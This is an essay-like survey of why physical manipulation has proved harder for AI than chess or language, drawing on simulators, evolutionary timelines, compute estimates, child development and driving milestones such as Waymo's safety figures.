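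- Factories run thousands of robots around the clock. Companies save little of the data, and one spot weld is much like the next.
- Simulators can generate motion data cheaply. They work well for flying, walking and even backflips, but are notoriously unreliable for handling objects, where the outcome depends on friction and tiny deformations. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

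In Nautilus' interview *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), David Chapman, a former AI researcher at MIT, used blueberry jam to argue against simulators. Jam has no particular shape, and its half-squashed berries behave differently from the runny parts. Its atoms obey the laws of physics, but nobody could make breakfast by calculating what they will do. He thought we could never make an entirely accurate model of the real world. This seems right, but a learner often doesn't need one. Simulations of walking are inexact too, and robots trained in them can walk. The errors matter only if they change the outcome, which varies a lot from one physical task to another, and in this respect walking is closer to chess than dishwashing is.

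Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with the optimists about timing. The Robot Report lists Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and NVIDIA, among those who believe an approach like the one behind chatbots will give humanoid robots the skills of surgeons or butlers within a few years. Goldberg would start with machines that conventional engineering has made reliable enough to sell, such as Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's sorters, and have them collect data as they work. He has a commercial interest in this plan, but it does address the main obstacle, the shortage of physical data. Language models learn from internet text that people wrote for other purposes. Robots that record their movements during commercial work would likewise produce training data as a by-product.

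### Closed and open domains

In his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws the main boundary between closed domains like chess, which have a full set of rules, and open ones like law and scientific research. Like Dreyfus, he argues that researchers have taken success with one kind of task as evidence about another.

Narayanan suggests two reasons why open domains might stay hard. The first is that they lack verifiers, so no system can write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which were good. The second is a lack of knowledge, since a machine can't quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning if it needs facts that medicine hasn't discovered. He offers both only as possibilities, but it counts in their favor that they also apply to people, who reason badly when feedback is poor.

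This division cuts across the three stages. Legal reasoning belongs to the language stage, yet its feedback is worse than that of many physical tasks, since a camera can see whether the glass is standing on the shelf. Chapman's preferred challenge for robots was dancing, which nobody can win or lose. A rough comparison of six tasks shows how unevenly the difficulties fall:

| Task | Simulator | Usable human record | Quick, reliable check |
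|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact | Large, but unnecessary | Yes |
| Formal proof | Exact | Small | Yes |
| Legal argument | None | Large | No |
| Walking | Good enough | Small | Yes |
| Putting away dishes | Poor | Small | Usually |
| Dancing with a partner | Poor | Small | No |

Chess is at least as easy as every other task in every column, but the other tasks can't be ranked in a single order. Legal argument is much better recorded than putting away dishes, but success is much harder to check. Which of the two is harder depends on how well a large record makes up for poor feedback. For language models, a large record has made up for a good deal, which counts against treating the lack of a verifier as an absolute barrier.

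Narayanan also doubts the evidence for Moravec's paradox. AI researchers aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or in tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. The tasks that remain will tend to be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, even if no such pattern holds across tasks in general.

He calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics will stay hard. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. The main scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips. The warning is a fair one for structural arguments generally, because they can explain why today's methods struggle with a task but not when a better method will arrive.

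### AlphaProof and experience without a body

AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, shows how far learning from experience can go without a body once somebody has closed the domain. Mathematics as people normally write it is partly open, because judging whether a proof works takes an expert. AlphaProof instead works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

Most mathematical problems aren't written in Lean, so AlphaProof first needed a supply of problems that were. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the language model Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal statements. A bad translation can still be useful if it is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove. AlphaProof then practised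 on these statements in much the way AlphaZero practised chess, with the proof checker in place of the rules.

The resulting system solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry, a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six, which Nature Asia (2025) equates with a silver medallist's score. By Silver and Sutton's figures, the first system had generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started with.

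This is good evidence that a machine can learn mostly from its own experience in a domain much larger than chess. It is weaker evidence that the machine can do without people. Human proofs were a tiny part of the data, but people had written the million original problems and built the checker.

Automatic tests can check programs much as a proof checker checks proofs, so the same approach should carry over fairly well to programming. It is less clear what could check work in a kitchen. A million household chores would have to be turned into exercises that a computer can run and score. That would require a simulator, and Goldberg says nobody has such a simulator for handling objects.

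### Whether intelligence needs a body

AlphaProof has no body and does mathematics better than most people, but some researchers think a machine can't be generally intelligent without dealing with the physical world. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, defends this view in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). He argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be able to repair a car, untie a knot or prepare food, and that building a multimodal system by combining a model of each kind of data, such as text, images and actions, won't achieve this in the near term.

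Spiegel's main argument begins with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a neural network on lists of legal Othello moves and found that they could work out the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Some people take this as a sign that language models, which also learn from sequences of symbols, build an internal model of the world. Spiegel replies that a list of moves fully determines the state of an Othello board, whereas a description in words doesn't fully determine the state of a room. Two people can play Othello with pen and paper, which isn't possible for a physical task like sweeping a floor. Even the Othello network seems to have learned some unreliable shortcuts, such as inferring that one square is empty because its name hasn't appeared before another's.

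He suspects that language models are full of such shortcuts. A person knows that a fridge can't be inside an apple because fridges are bigger, but a model that has never perceived either could give the same answer by learning a special grammatical rule about the two words. With enough text, it could learn a vast number of these rules.

The floor-sweeping example doesn't show that physical skill requires anything beyond computation, because a robot's controller also works by manipulating numbers. The controller has information that the text lacks about how this broom moves on this floor. Read this way, Spiegel's argument is similar to Goldberg's. Spiegel himself says that scaling worked for language because large amounts of naturally occurring text already existed, and that no equivalent data exists for embodied action.

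Failures of common sense are also weak evidence of what text can't teach. In April 2024, Gurevich and Blass told Google's chatbot Gemini that they had put two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space, and asked how many there would be after a month. Gemini answered five, overlooking that animals eat one another, breed and die. When Gurevich and Blass tried again in early May, Gemini did better, though not perfectly.

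Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (a different Narayanan) take the other side in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026). By grounding they mean that symbols get consistent meanings from things outside the system of symbols. They define intelligence as having four properties and argue that none of them requires a body:

- Motivation requires some states to be better than others. The values have to come from outside the symbols, but a digital environment can supply them.
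- Prediction doesn't even require grounding, as language models show by predicting text so well.
- Understanding causes requires an agent to act and observe what changes, which it can do in any environment with consistent rules.
- Learning from experience requires a way to tell good states from bad and a way to reach better ones. Programs that master chess and Go have both.

Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language-model agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It writes and sells software, keeps notes in files, compares what each activity earns and does more of whatever pays best. A human assistant passes identity checks and transfers money but contributes no ideas. The example makes it plausible that an agent without a body could do much that people would call intelligent. But the agent still relies on a human body whenever it needs the assistant, and they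 also assume that computation costs almost nothing.

Much of this dispute is about how to define intelligence. Spiegel includes physical problems among those a general intelligence must be able to solve, so a bodiless system that can't solve them fails by definition. Ma and Narayanan allow that physical intuition may need a body but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because it's hard to build a digital environment that is both consistent and rich enough. If they are right that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition, a machine could be intelligent and still be unable to pour a glass of water, but teaching it to pour would take just as much physical data as if they were wrong.

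## Arguments from evolution and child development

Perception, movement, language and reasoning took very different amounts of time to evolve. Several researchers have used these times to explain why computers are better at playing chess than at picking up chess pieces, and a few have used them to estimate how much work remains. If the time a skill took to evolve measures how hard it is to engineer, the gaps between the three stages could be compared in years of evolution, a unit that doesn't depend on the history of computing.

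### Moravec's explanation of his paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that computers handled checkers and intelligence tests fairly easily but struggled to match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes his explanation that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain "a billion years of experience" of the world and how to survive in it, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people haven't mastered it yet. On this view, a machine can match human reasoning much more easily than human eyesight.

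Arithmetic is the clearest case of a task that seems hard because the brain is badly organised for it, not because it requires much computation. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, estimated that a person doing a sum by hand uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be a million times as fast as a computer that performs a million instructions a second.

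### Brooks's timeline

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, used evolutionary dates to argue about which part of intelligence is hardest. He dated the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million and mammals to 250 million. He placed the arrival of humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million years ago, and agriculture, writing and expert knowledge all within the last 19,000 years. He concluded that problem solving, language, expertise and reason are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By "the essence of being and reacting" he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

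Several of his dates are wrong by current estimates:

| Event | Brooks's date | Usual date today |
|---|---|---|
| First reptiles | 370 million years ago | about 315 million |
| First dinosaurs | 330 million | about 235 million |
| First primates | 120 million | about 60 to 80 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | about 300,000 |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | about 12,000 |
| Writing | less than 5,000 | about 5,200 |

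Brooks's intervals don't add up either. He puts photosynthetic plants a billion years after the first cells and fish almost a billion and a half years after that, which would make fish about a billion years old instead of 550 million. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* says that the fourfold expansion of the hominid brain only started 2.5 million years ago, so Brooks's date for humans marks the beginning of that expansion rather than its end.

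These errors barely weaken his argument, and moving modern humans closer to the present strengthens it. A more serious problem is that he seems to count all the earlier time as time spent evolving perception and movement. For most of those three billion years there were no animals. Life was evolving photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular bodies, none of which a robot builder who can buy motors and batteries needs to repeat. It would be fairer to start from the first animals with nervous systems, which Moravec dates to about 550 million years ago.

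The timeline also has no date for language, because speech leaves no fossils. If language is between 100,000 and 2.5 million years old, perception and movement have been developing for 220 to 5,500 times as long. On these figures, language appeared at most 2.5 million years before chess and more than 547 million years after the first nervous systems. In years of evolution, the gap between language and embodied skill is therefore over 200 times the gap between games and language. Anyone who believes the two gaps are similar has to measure them in something other than years.

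Moravec used the same unit to reach an optimistic forecast. He reasoned that animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and that robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years. If evolutionary time roughly estimates engineering difficulty, robots should cover the remaining 350 million years in about 35, by the late 2030s. At that pace, the last 2.5 million years of evolution would take only the final three months. But programmers, unlike evolution, don't have to build each ability on the ones before it, and computers learned to write fluent English well before the end of his schedule. The robot with a lizard-like mind that he thought might do almost any simple chore by 2020 did not arrive on time.

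Brooks anticipated a similar argument, that his dates could be read the other way. Everything sped up once evolution had symbols, so symbols must have been the key invention and AI researchers could skip "the early morass". He answered that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than robots built his way, with simple connections between sensing and acting. His robot Allen used sonar to avoid obstacles, wander about and head for distant places. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, chased moving objects under the control of a single chip with 256 logic gates.

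These robots were weaker evidence about language than about robotics. In one respect they also count against Brooks's timeline, since a chip with 256 gates reproduced a simple version of something animals took a very long time to evolve. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what it can do without concepts. Language models have since strengthened the reading that Brooks rejected, because they learned language without first learning to perceive and act in the world, although they learned it from the writing of people who had.

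The rest did not turn out to be simple for robots that could already react, either. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks credited his approach with more than 20 million robots in people's homes. But he also scored four approaches to AI against a human child, on a scale he admitted was subjective, and gave each approach eight or nine points and the child six hundred. He thought human-level AI would probably take hundreds of years.

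### What the genome can hold

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation is inadequate because a skill's age alone doesn't make it hard to copy. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that natural selection must have strongly favored improvements in the skill. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so there was little pressure to improve until humans began to accumulate culture. Seeing and moving well have always been useful to animals, so these skills meet both conditions.

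His version also separates what evolution contributes to a skill from what the individual learns:

1. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each one's strength takes a byte to record, they hold 100 terabytes.
2. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. Much of that has nothing to do with the brain, since people share a significant portion of it with plants.
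3. The genome is therefore far too small to list the strengths of the connections. It can only specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts.
4. So the brain must acquire most of its detailed wiring by learning during life, and evolution resembles the design of a neural network more than the training of one.

The figure of 400 megabytes looks too low. Each of the genome's 3 billion positions holds one of four bases, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The correction doesn't undermine the argument, because 100 terabytes is still about 130,000 times as much.

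The third step is less secure. A genome too small to list every connection could still determine many of them, just as a short computer program can draw a large, intricate pattern. Foals can walk within hours of birth, before they have had much chance to learn. Erdil allows for basic instincts, but the more wiring an animal inherits, the more its learning during life understates what a machine starting from nothing would need. The understatement is probably largest for perception and movement, where natural selection has had the most time to produce shortcuts.

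### The computation in one lifetime

Erdil next estimates how much computation a person's learning takes. He treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one FLOP and assumes that a synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second:

10^14 synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second

A person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so:

10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

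Moravec had reached the lower end of the first range by a different method. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million parts of an image, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take more than a billion instructions a second. He scaled this up by weight to get almost 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. He called this "a risky extrapolation", since it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. Both methods rely on a guess about how much computing a piece of nerve tissue does, so their agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

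Erdil points out that the largest AI systems already use more computation and much more data than a brain does, so they would be superhuman if their algorithms were as efficient as the brain's. He infers that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks, and speculates that it trains a very large network on little data by using only a small part of the network at a time.

If he is right, this is a serious problem for the claim that more computing power will get machines from language to embodied learning, because developers already have access to as much computation as a child uses. A defender of the claim could reply that developers have used it mostly on text and images rather than on a robot's own experience. The comparison would be much more convincing if someone had given a robot as much computation and physical experience as a child has, and it had still failed.

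### One lifetime or all of evolution

In a 2020 draft report on biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra gave a lifetime estimate of about 10^24 FLOP, in the middle of Erdil's range, and an estimate of about 10^41 FLOP for rerunning evolution. Cotra got the larger number by assuming that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of them in tiny worms, together perform about 10^25 FLOP a second, then multiplying by the roughly 10^16 seconds over which nervous systems have been evolving.

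The two figures differ by a factor of 10^17 because the lifetime estimate is the computation needed to train a learner that starts out as good as a newborn's brain, while the evolutionary estimate is the computation needed to find such a learner by mutation and selection. If the largest training runs grew by half an order of magnitude a year, as in the earlier invented example, going from one figure to the other would take 34 years. The biological estimates therefore leave the date very uncertain, even if both calculations are right.

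Engineers probably don't need to repeat evolution's whole search. They can study the brain, and they can discard a bad design without waiting for natural selection to eliminate it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, added in his notes *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that evolution could not have reached some possible designs. Every intermediate step in evolution has to be an animal that survives, while an engineer can start from scratch. McCarthy also doubted that extra computation could replace ideas. He saw no guarantee that the AI methods of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he thought the shortest path might well include a millionfold increase.

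### Low variation between people

There is no direct record of how strongly natural selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests measuring how much people differ at it. Selection tends to remove inferior versions of anything vital, so a skill at which everybody is about equally good has probably been under strong selection. Mathematicians differ enormously in ability, but nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's. Erdil would compare people with equal training, because the average person has practised walking far more than topology.

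Low variation between people in a skill is better evidence of past selection than of difficulty. It suggests that evolution had time to find a good design, but doesn't show how complicated that design is. Almost everyone blinks equally well, because blinking is old and animals need to protect their eyes, yet a cheap motor can open and close a plastic eyelid. Erdil concedes that more time helps only if there is a better design left to find, and he takes the poor performance of AI on some old skills as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that there was.

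### Whether elapsed time measures difficulty

Brooks and Moravec both assume that the longer a step took evolution, the harder it was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model that undermines this assumption for the most improbable steps. He supposed that intelligent life requires several steps in sequence and that a planet stays habitable only for a limited time. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time".

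Suppose there are two such steps, one with an expected wait of 10 windows and the other of 1,000, so the second is a hundred times as hard. Both finish in time on only about 1 planet in 20,000, and observers can exist only on those planets. The two steps may have taken quite different times on any one of these planets, but their average times across all of them are almost equal.

To see why, let *a* be the time taken by the first step and *b* the time taken by the second, both measured in windows. Their probability densities are:

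0.1 × e^(−0.1a) and 0.001 × e^(−0.001b)

Success requires that *a* + *b* is at most 1. Over that short range, the first density falls only from 0.1 to about 0.09, and the second barely changes, so the combinations of *a* and *b* that fit into the window are about equally likely. The two completion times are therefore distributed roughly like two random points on a line, which on average cut it into three equal parts, so each step takes about a third of the window on average and about a third is left over. The exact averages are 0.328 for the step with an expected wait of 10 windows and 0.336 for the one with an expected wait of 1,000.

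With *n* hard steps, each takes about 1/(*n* + 1) of the window on average, however hard it is. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, used this to show that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't prove that it starts easily. Watson (2008) estimated that there were about four hard steps. Life is about 4 billion years old, and Earth will remain habitable for complex organisms for only about another billion. Four steps in a window of 5 billion years should take about a billion years each and leave a billion over, which fits the time remaining. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, defends the model with roughly three to nine steps.

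Unlike a hard step, an easy step with an expected wait of, say, a hundredth of the available window usually takes about that long, so a short interval is evidence that a step was easy. If language had been one of Watson's four hard steps, the chance of its taking no more than 2.5 million years would have been about 1 in 500. This supports Brooks's claim that language was easy for evolution, at least compared with the hardest steps. But it doesn't support his use of the long interval before language, since a billion-year delay could come from a step that was slightly improbable or from one that was almost impossible.

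The calculation for language also depends on the starting date. Apes and monkeys lived for tens of millions of years without developing language. If their brains were already nearly sufficient for it, language took much longer than 2.5 million years to evolve, and the step may have been much harder than it looks.

The environment can also cause delays. Perhaps complex cells and large animals couldn't survive on the early Earth, and each appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed it. In that case there may have been few hard steps or none, and the long intervals on Brooks's timeline would reflect how long the planet's surface took to change rather than how difficult perception and movement are.

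### Observation selection

In their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom apply similar reasoning to the argument that engineers can build intelligence because blind evolution did. Anyone who asks how often evolution produces intelligence belongs to a species in which it did. We would see that success on Earth whether evolution succeeds on every suitable planet or on one in 10^30, so it tells us very little about how often evolution succeeds.

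This also affects Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP, which counts the computation on a single planet where intelligence evolved. If only one planet in a thousand produces intelligence, the average search takes about a thousand times as much computation, or 10^44 FLOP. The estimate for rerunning evolution is therefore a safe upper limit on what engineers would need, but only if Earth wasn't exceptionally lucky.

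Luck could have helped only so much. If Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, the hard-step model allows only a handful of hard steps so far. Shulman and Bostrom argue that selection effects could not have sped up hundreds or thousands of steps, and so could not have accelerated the whole course of brain evolution. Human intelligence may still have required a few extraordinary accidents, but it's hard to argue that every improvement to the brain was one.

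Abilities that evolved in other lineages are better evidence, because our existence doesn't depend on them. Moravec's *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) uses such abilities to argue that building mobile robots was a direct path to human-level AI. Plants and animals that stay in one place have neither complex nervous systems nor image-forming eyes. Octopuses and squid, the fast-moving relatives of slow and nearly blind shellfish, have both, although their last common ancestor with us was a kind of worm with a few neurons. Moravec describes an octopus that, when given a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probed the bowl from several sides, then held it with some of its arms, pulled out the cork with another and ate the lobster.

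Sophisticated perception and movement have therefore evolved at least twice, while full language appears to have evolved once. Judged by the number of independent origins, language looks harder, which reverses Brooks's ranking by elapsed time. The count isn't decisive, because the first species to acquire language would see only one origin, even if others might acquire it over the next hundred million years. Still, it is inconsistent to treat the speed of language's evolution as evidence that it is easy while ignoring its apparently single origin.

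### The choice of tasks

Narayanan's main objection to Moravec's paradox is that AI researchers work on a biased sample of tasks. Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. Knowing that people find a task hard would then not help you predict whether machines will. But if researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and the paradox looks like a general law. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has tested the paradox on an unbiased sample.

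This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is a weaker objection to the evolutionary explanation, which concerns how old a skill is and how strongly selection has acted on it. Testing that explanation would require a list of skills chosen independently of it, with the age of each and the engineering effort it took, and the result isn't obvious. Bennett (2024), in slides on the evolution of the brain, attributes trial-and-error learning to the early vertebrates, so it is hundreds of millions of years older than language. Yet Turing had built a simple version of it by 1950. The principle of learning from reward was easy to copy, though learning to handle objects that way has been very hard.

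Erdil replies to a stronger claim, that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. He considers brains and artificial neural networks fundamentally similar, so he expects tasks that are hard for one to be hard for the other, though natural selection obscures the relationship because it works slowly and improves only what helps animals reproduce. Such a relationship is plausible within a single skill, where selection has acted on every case alike. For example, both people and programs find a blurred photograph harder to recognise than a sharp one. Comparing different skills, such as seeing and arithmetic, is harder because one must first correct for unequal amounts of selection, which variation between people measures only roughly.

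### Whether reasoning depends on older skills

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could learn without the abilities animals evolved first. Moravec partly agreed, writing that reasoning works only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. His essay *Ripples and Puddles* describes how bookkeeping uses older faculties, because people recognise written symbols the way their ancestors identified berries and handle pencils the way their ancestors handled hunting sticks. But Moravec also praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks by applying rules to symbols. Narayanan replies that such programs failed outside narrow domains with fixed rules because they lacked common sense.

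If he is right, Brooks's dates show only that language was easy to add to an animal that already had everything else. The total difficulty of producing language includes the difficulty of producing those older abilities, so the dates don't show that language would be as easy to add to a system that lacks them.

Language models are a partial counterexample. They write programs and discuss legal cases without ever having moved or seen anything as an animal does, so machines evidently don't need, in their original form, the perceptual and motor skills that animals and children develop first. The models may have reconstructed parts of these skills from text, which contains a great deal about how objects and people behave. Whether they did so or managed without the skills, we can infer little about the difficulty of embodied skill from the difficulty of building language models, because text offers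 no similar shortcut for learning the forces involved in gripping a wet glass.

### The order in which children learn

Children go through the three stages in nearly the opposite order to machines. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, describe how babies learn to recognise objects and use their hands, and then to sit, crawl, stand and walk, before they speak fluently. Children learn to read and to play games like chess years later. The stages overlap, since many children say their first words at about the age they start to walk and can hold a conversation before they can tie their shoes.

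Time is a misleading measure of difficulty. Children take about a year to walk and about three to speak fluently, which suggests that speech is harder. But movement took hundreds of millions of years to evolve from the first nervous systems, and language took a tiny fraction of that, which suggests the opposite. Both measurements are roughly right. A child learns to walk quickly because, unlike a robot, it inherits a body and brain already suited to walking.

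Stefik and Price want robots to develop in the same order as children, starting with some innate abilities, learning about objects by handling them, learning from people, and only later acquiring speech and reading. They give the example of a toddler whose father is carrying presents to a closet with both arms full. The toddler, who could barely see or move two years earlier, leaves his blocks, runs over and opens the door. To do the same, a robot would have to see what the father intends, realise that he will drop the presents if he frees a hand, and know that it could help.

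So far the developmental programme has produced less than the text-first approach it criticises. Stefik and Price report that developmental systems could perceive and manipulate objects but had not fully reached what they call the Speaking Gap, the stage of a toddler of about two whose speech isn't yet fluent. The systems were further still from the Reading Gap, which is learning skilfully and sceptically from written material. Stefik and Price compare systems trained on text to pedantic children with book knowledge and no experience. That may be fair, but those systems can talk and developmental systems haven't caught up, which is at least some evidence that machines don't have to learn in the same order as children.

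They also cite experiments by Christopher Völter and Ludwig Huber, who measured dogs' pupils with an eye tracker and found that dogs, like toddlers, have expectations about what happens when objects come into contact. Dogs can catch a frisbee and find their way around a cluttered room, so they have most of what Brooks meant by being and reacting. Yet they never learn to speak, even when they grow up in a house full of people talking to them, which suggests that language takes more than Brooks thought.

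## The historical record of years and computing power

Engineers have been building chess programs, chatbots and robots for decades, so one can judge the difficulty of each stage from the dates of their progress instead of inferring it from evolution. Those dates depend on what counts as success, and people who compare the stages often use a different standard for each without noticing.

The table below uses four milestones. The first is a working program that does the task, however badly. The second compares machines with an ordinary adult, and the third compares them with the best people. The fourth, routine use, begins when people who had no part in building a system rely on it without its builders present. Household manipulation means handling ordinary objects in homes, which excludes robot vacuum cleaners because they don't pick anything up. "Empty" means that no machine had reached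 the milestone by late 2026, or that nobody had shown that one had.

| Task | First working program | Near an ordinary adult | Near the best humans | Routine use | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 1977 | at most 1.5 × 10^22 (AlphaZero) |
| Go | 1968 | about 1990 | 2016 | late 1980s | 1.6 × 10^23 (AlphaGo Zero) |
| Open-ended language | 1966 | 2023 | No agreed date | 2022 | 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3); 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4); 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
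| Driving | 1987 | about 2023, in mapped areas | Empty | 2024, in some cities | Not published |
| Household manipulation | 2010 | Empty | Empty | Empty | 6.1 × 10^22 (π0.5); 5.8 × 10^23 (GR00T-N1.5) |

### Dates for games and language

Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played complete games on a full-sized chessboard in 1957. In 1967 MIT's Mac Hack became the first program to beat a person in a chess tournament. It also beat Dreyfus, who had emphasized an earlier program's loss to a child. Most adults play worse than even a weak tournament player, so programs may have reached the second milestone a little before 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By then shops had been selling chess computers for twenty years, because weaker machines were already useful opponents.

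Albert Zobrist's Go program beat beginners in 1968. The date when programs matched ordinary adults is uncertain, because most people outside East Asia have never played Go. Programs on sale around 1990 could compete with a casual player, but in 1997 Handtalk, one of the best, still needed a head start of eleven stones to beat strong players aged about twelve. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, in 2016.

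For language, the first date is 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that replied to anything a person typed, mostly by turning the person's own words into a question. The second is March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later had people chat for five minutes with an unseen partner and guess whether it was human. The judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Five minutes of small talk is a weak test. The second date could be 2020, with GPT-3, if the standard were only writing fluent paragraphs, and it would be later, or not yet reached, if the standard were a month of unsupervised office work.

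Routine use of language AI began with ChatGPT in November 2022, or by 1970 if translation counts, since the US Air Force was already using a computer to translate Russian then. There is no agreed date for when AI matched the best humans at language, because no single contest decides it. Models outscore specialists on many written tests, but nobody has settled which set of tests would show mastery of language.

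### Driving

Driving has the longest record of any embodied task in the table. That record is better evidence about controlling a body than about learning from a system's own experience, because developers also rely heavily on human driving and simulation.

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich had a van drive itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. Driverless cars then took longer to reach the public than an observer might have expected from these results. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip.

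DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. In the first, no vehicle got much beyond seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2007, six finished an urban course with other traffic on a closed air base. The vehicles improved greatly between the first two races, but each race tested only whether a car could get through one day.

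Such a day proves little about safety. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A computer ten times as dangerous would have one roughly every 27,000 miles, so it would have about a 90% chance of crossing the country without injuring anyone. Serious injuries are rarer, at about 0.21 crashes per million miles. To be 95% confident of beating that rate, a company would need around 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or about 5,000 trips across the United States.

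Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. According to Waymo's safety page, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June, up from more than 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer causing any injury (about 180 instead of 1,020).

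The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48% and account for nearly half of those that remain. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and even a car that drives very carefully can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

These are the company's own numbers, but its crash data come from reports that federal rules require, so outsiders can check them. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed and that analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways. 271 million miles is too few to say much about deaths, since the American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles and ordinary drivers would have caused about three over that distance.

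The table dates the milestone for ordinary adults to about 2023 because Waymo had by then driven 7 million driverless miles, enough for a first comparison with human drivers on injury crashes, though not on serious ones. The next cell is empty because nobody has published a comparison with the most careful drivers. The average driver's record includes crashes by drunk, exhausted and newly licensed people, so it can't be used in place of theirs.

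Routine use is a matter of degree. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026, by which time the company had expanded to 15 markets. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to regulatory data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which is a problem for the business more than for the technology.

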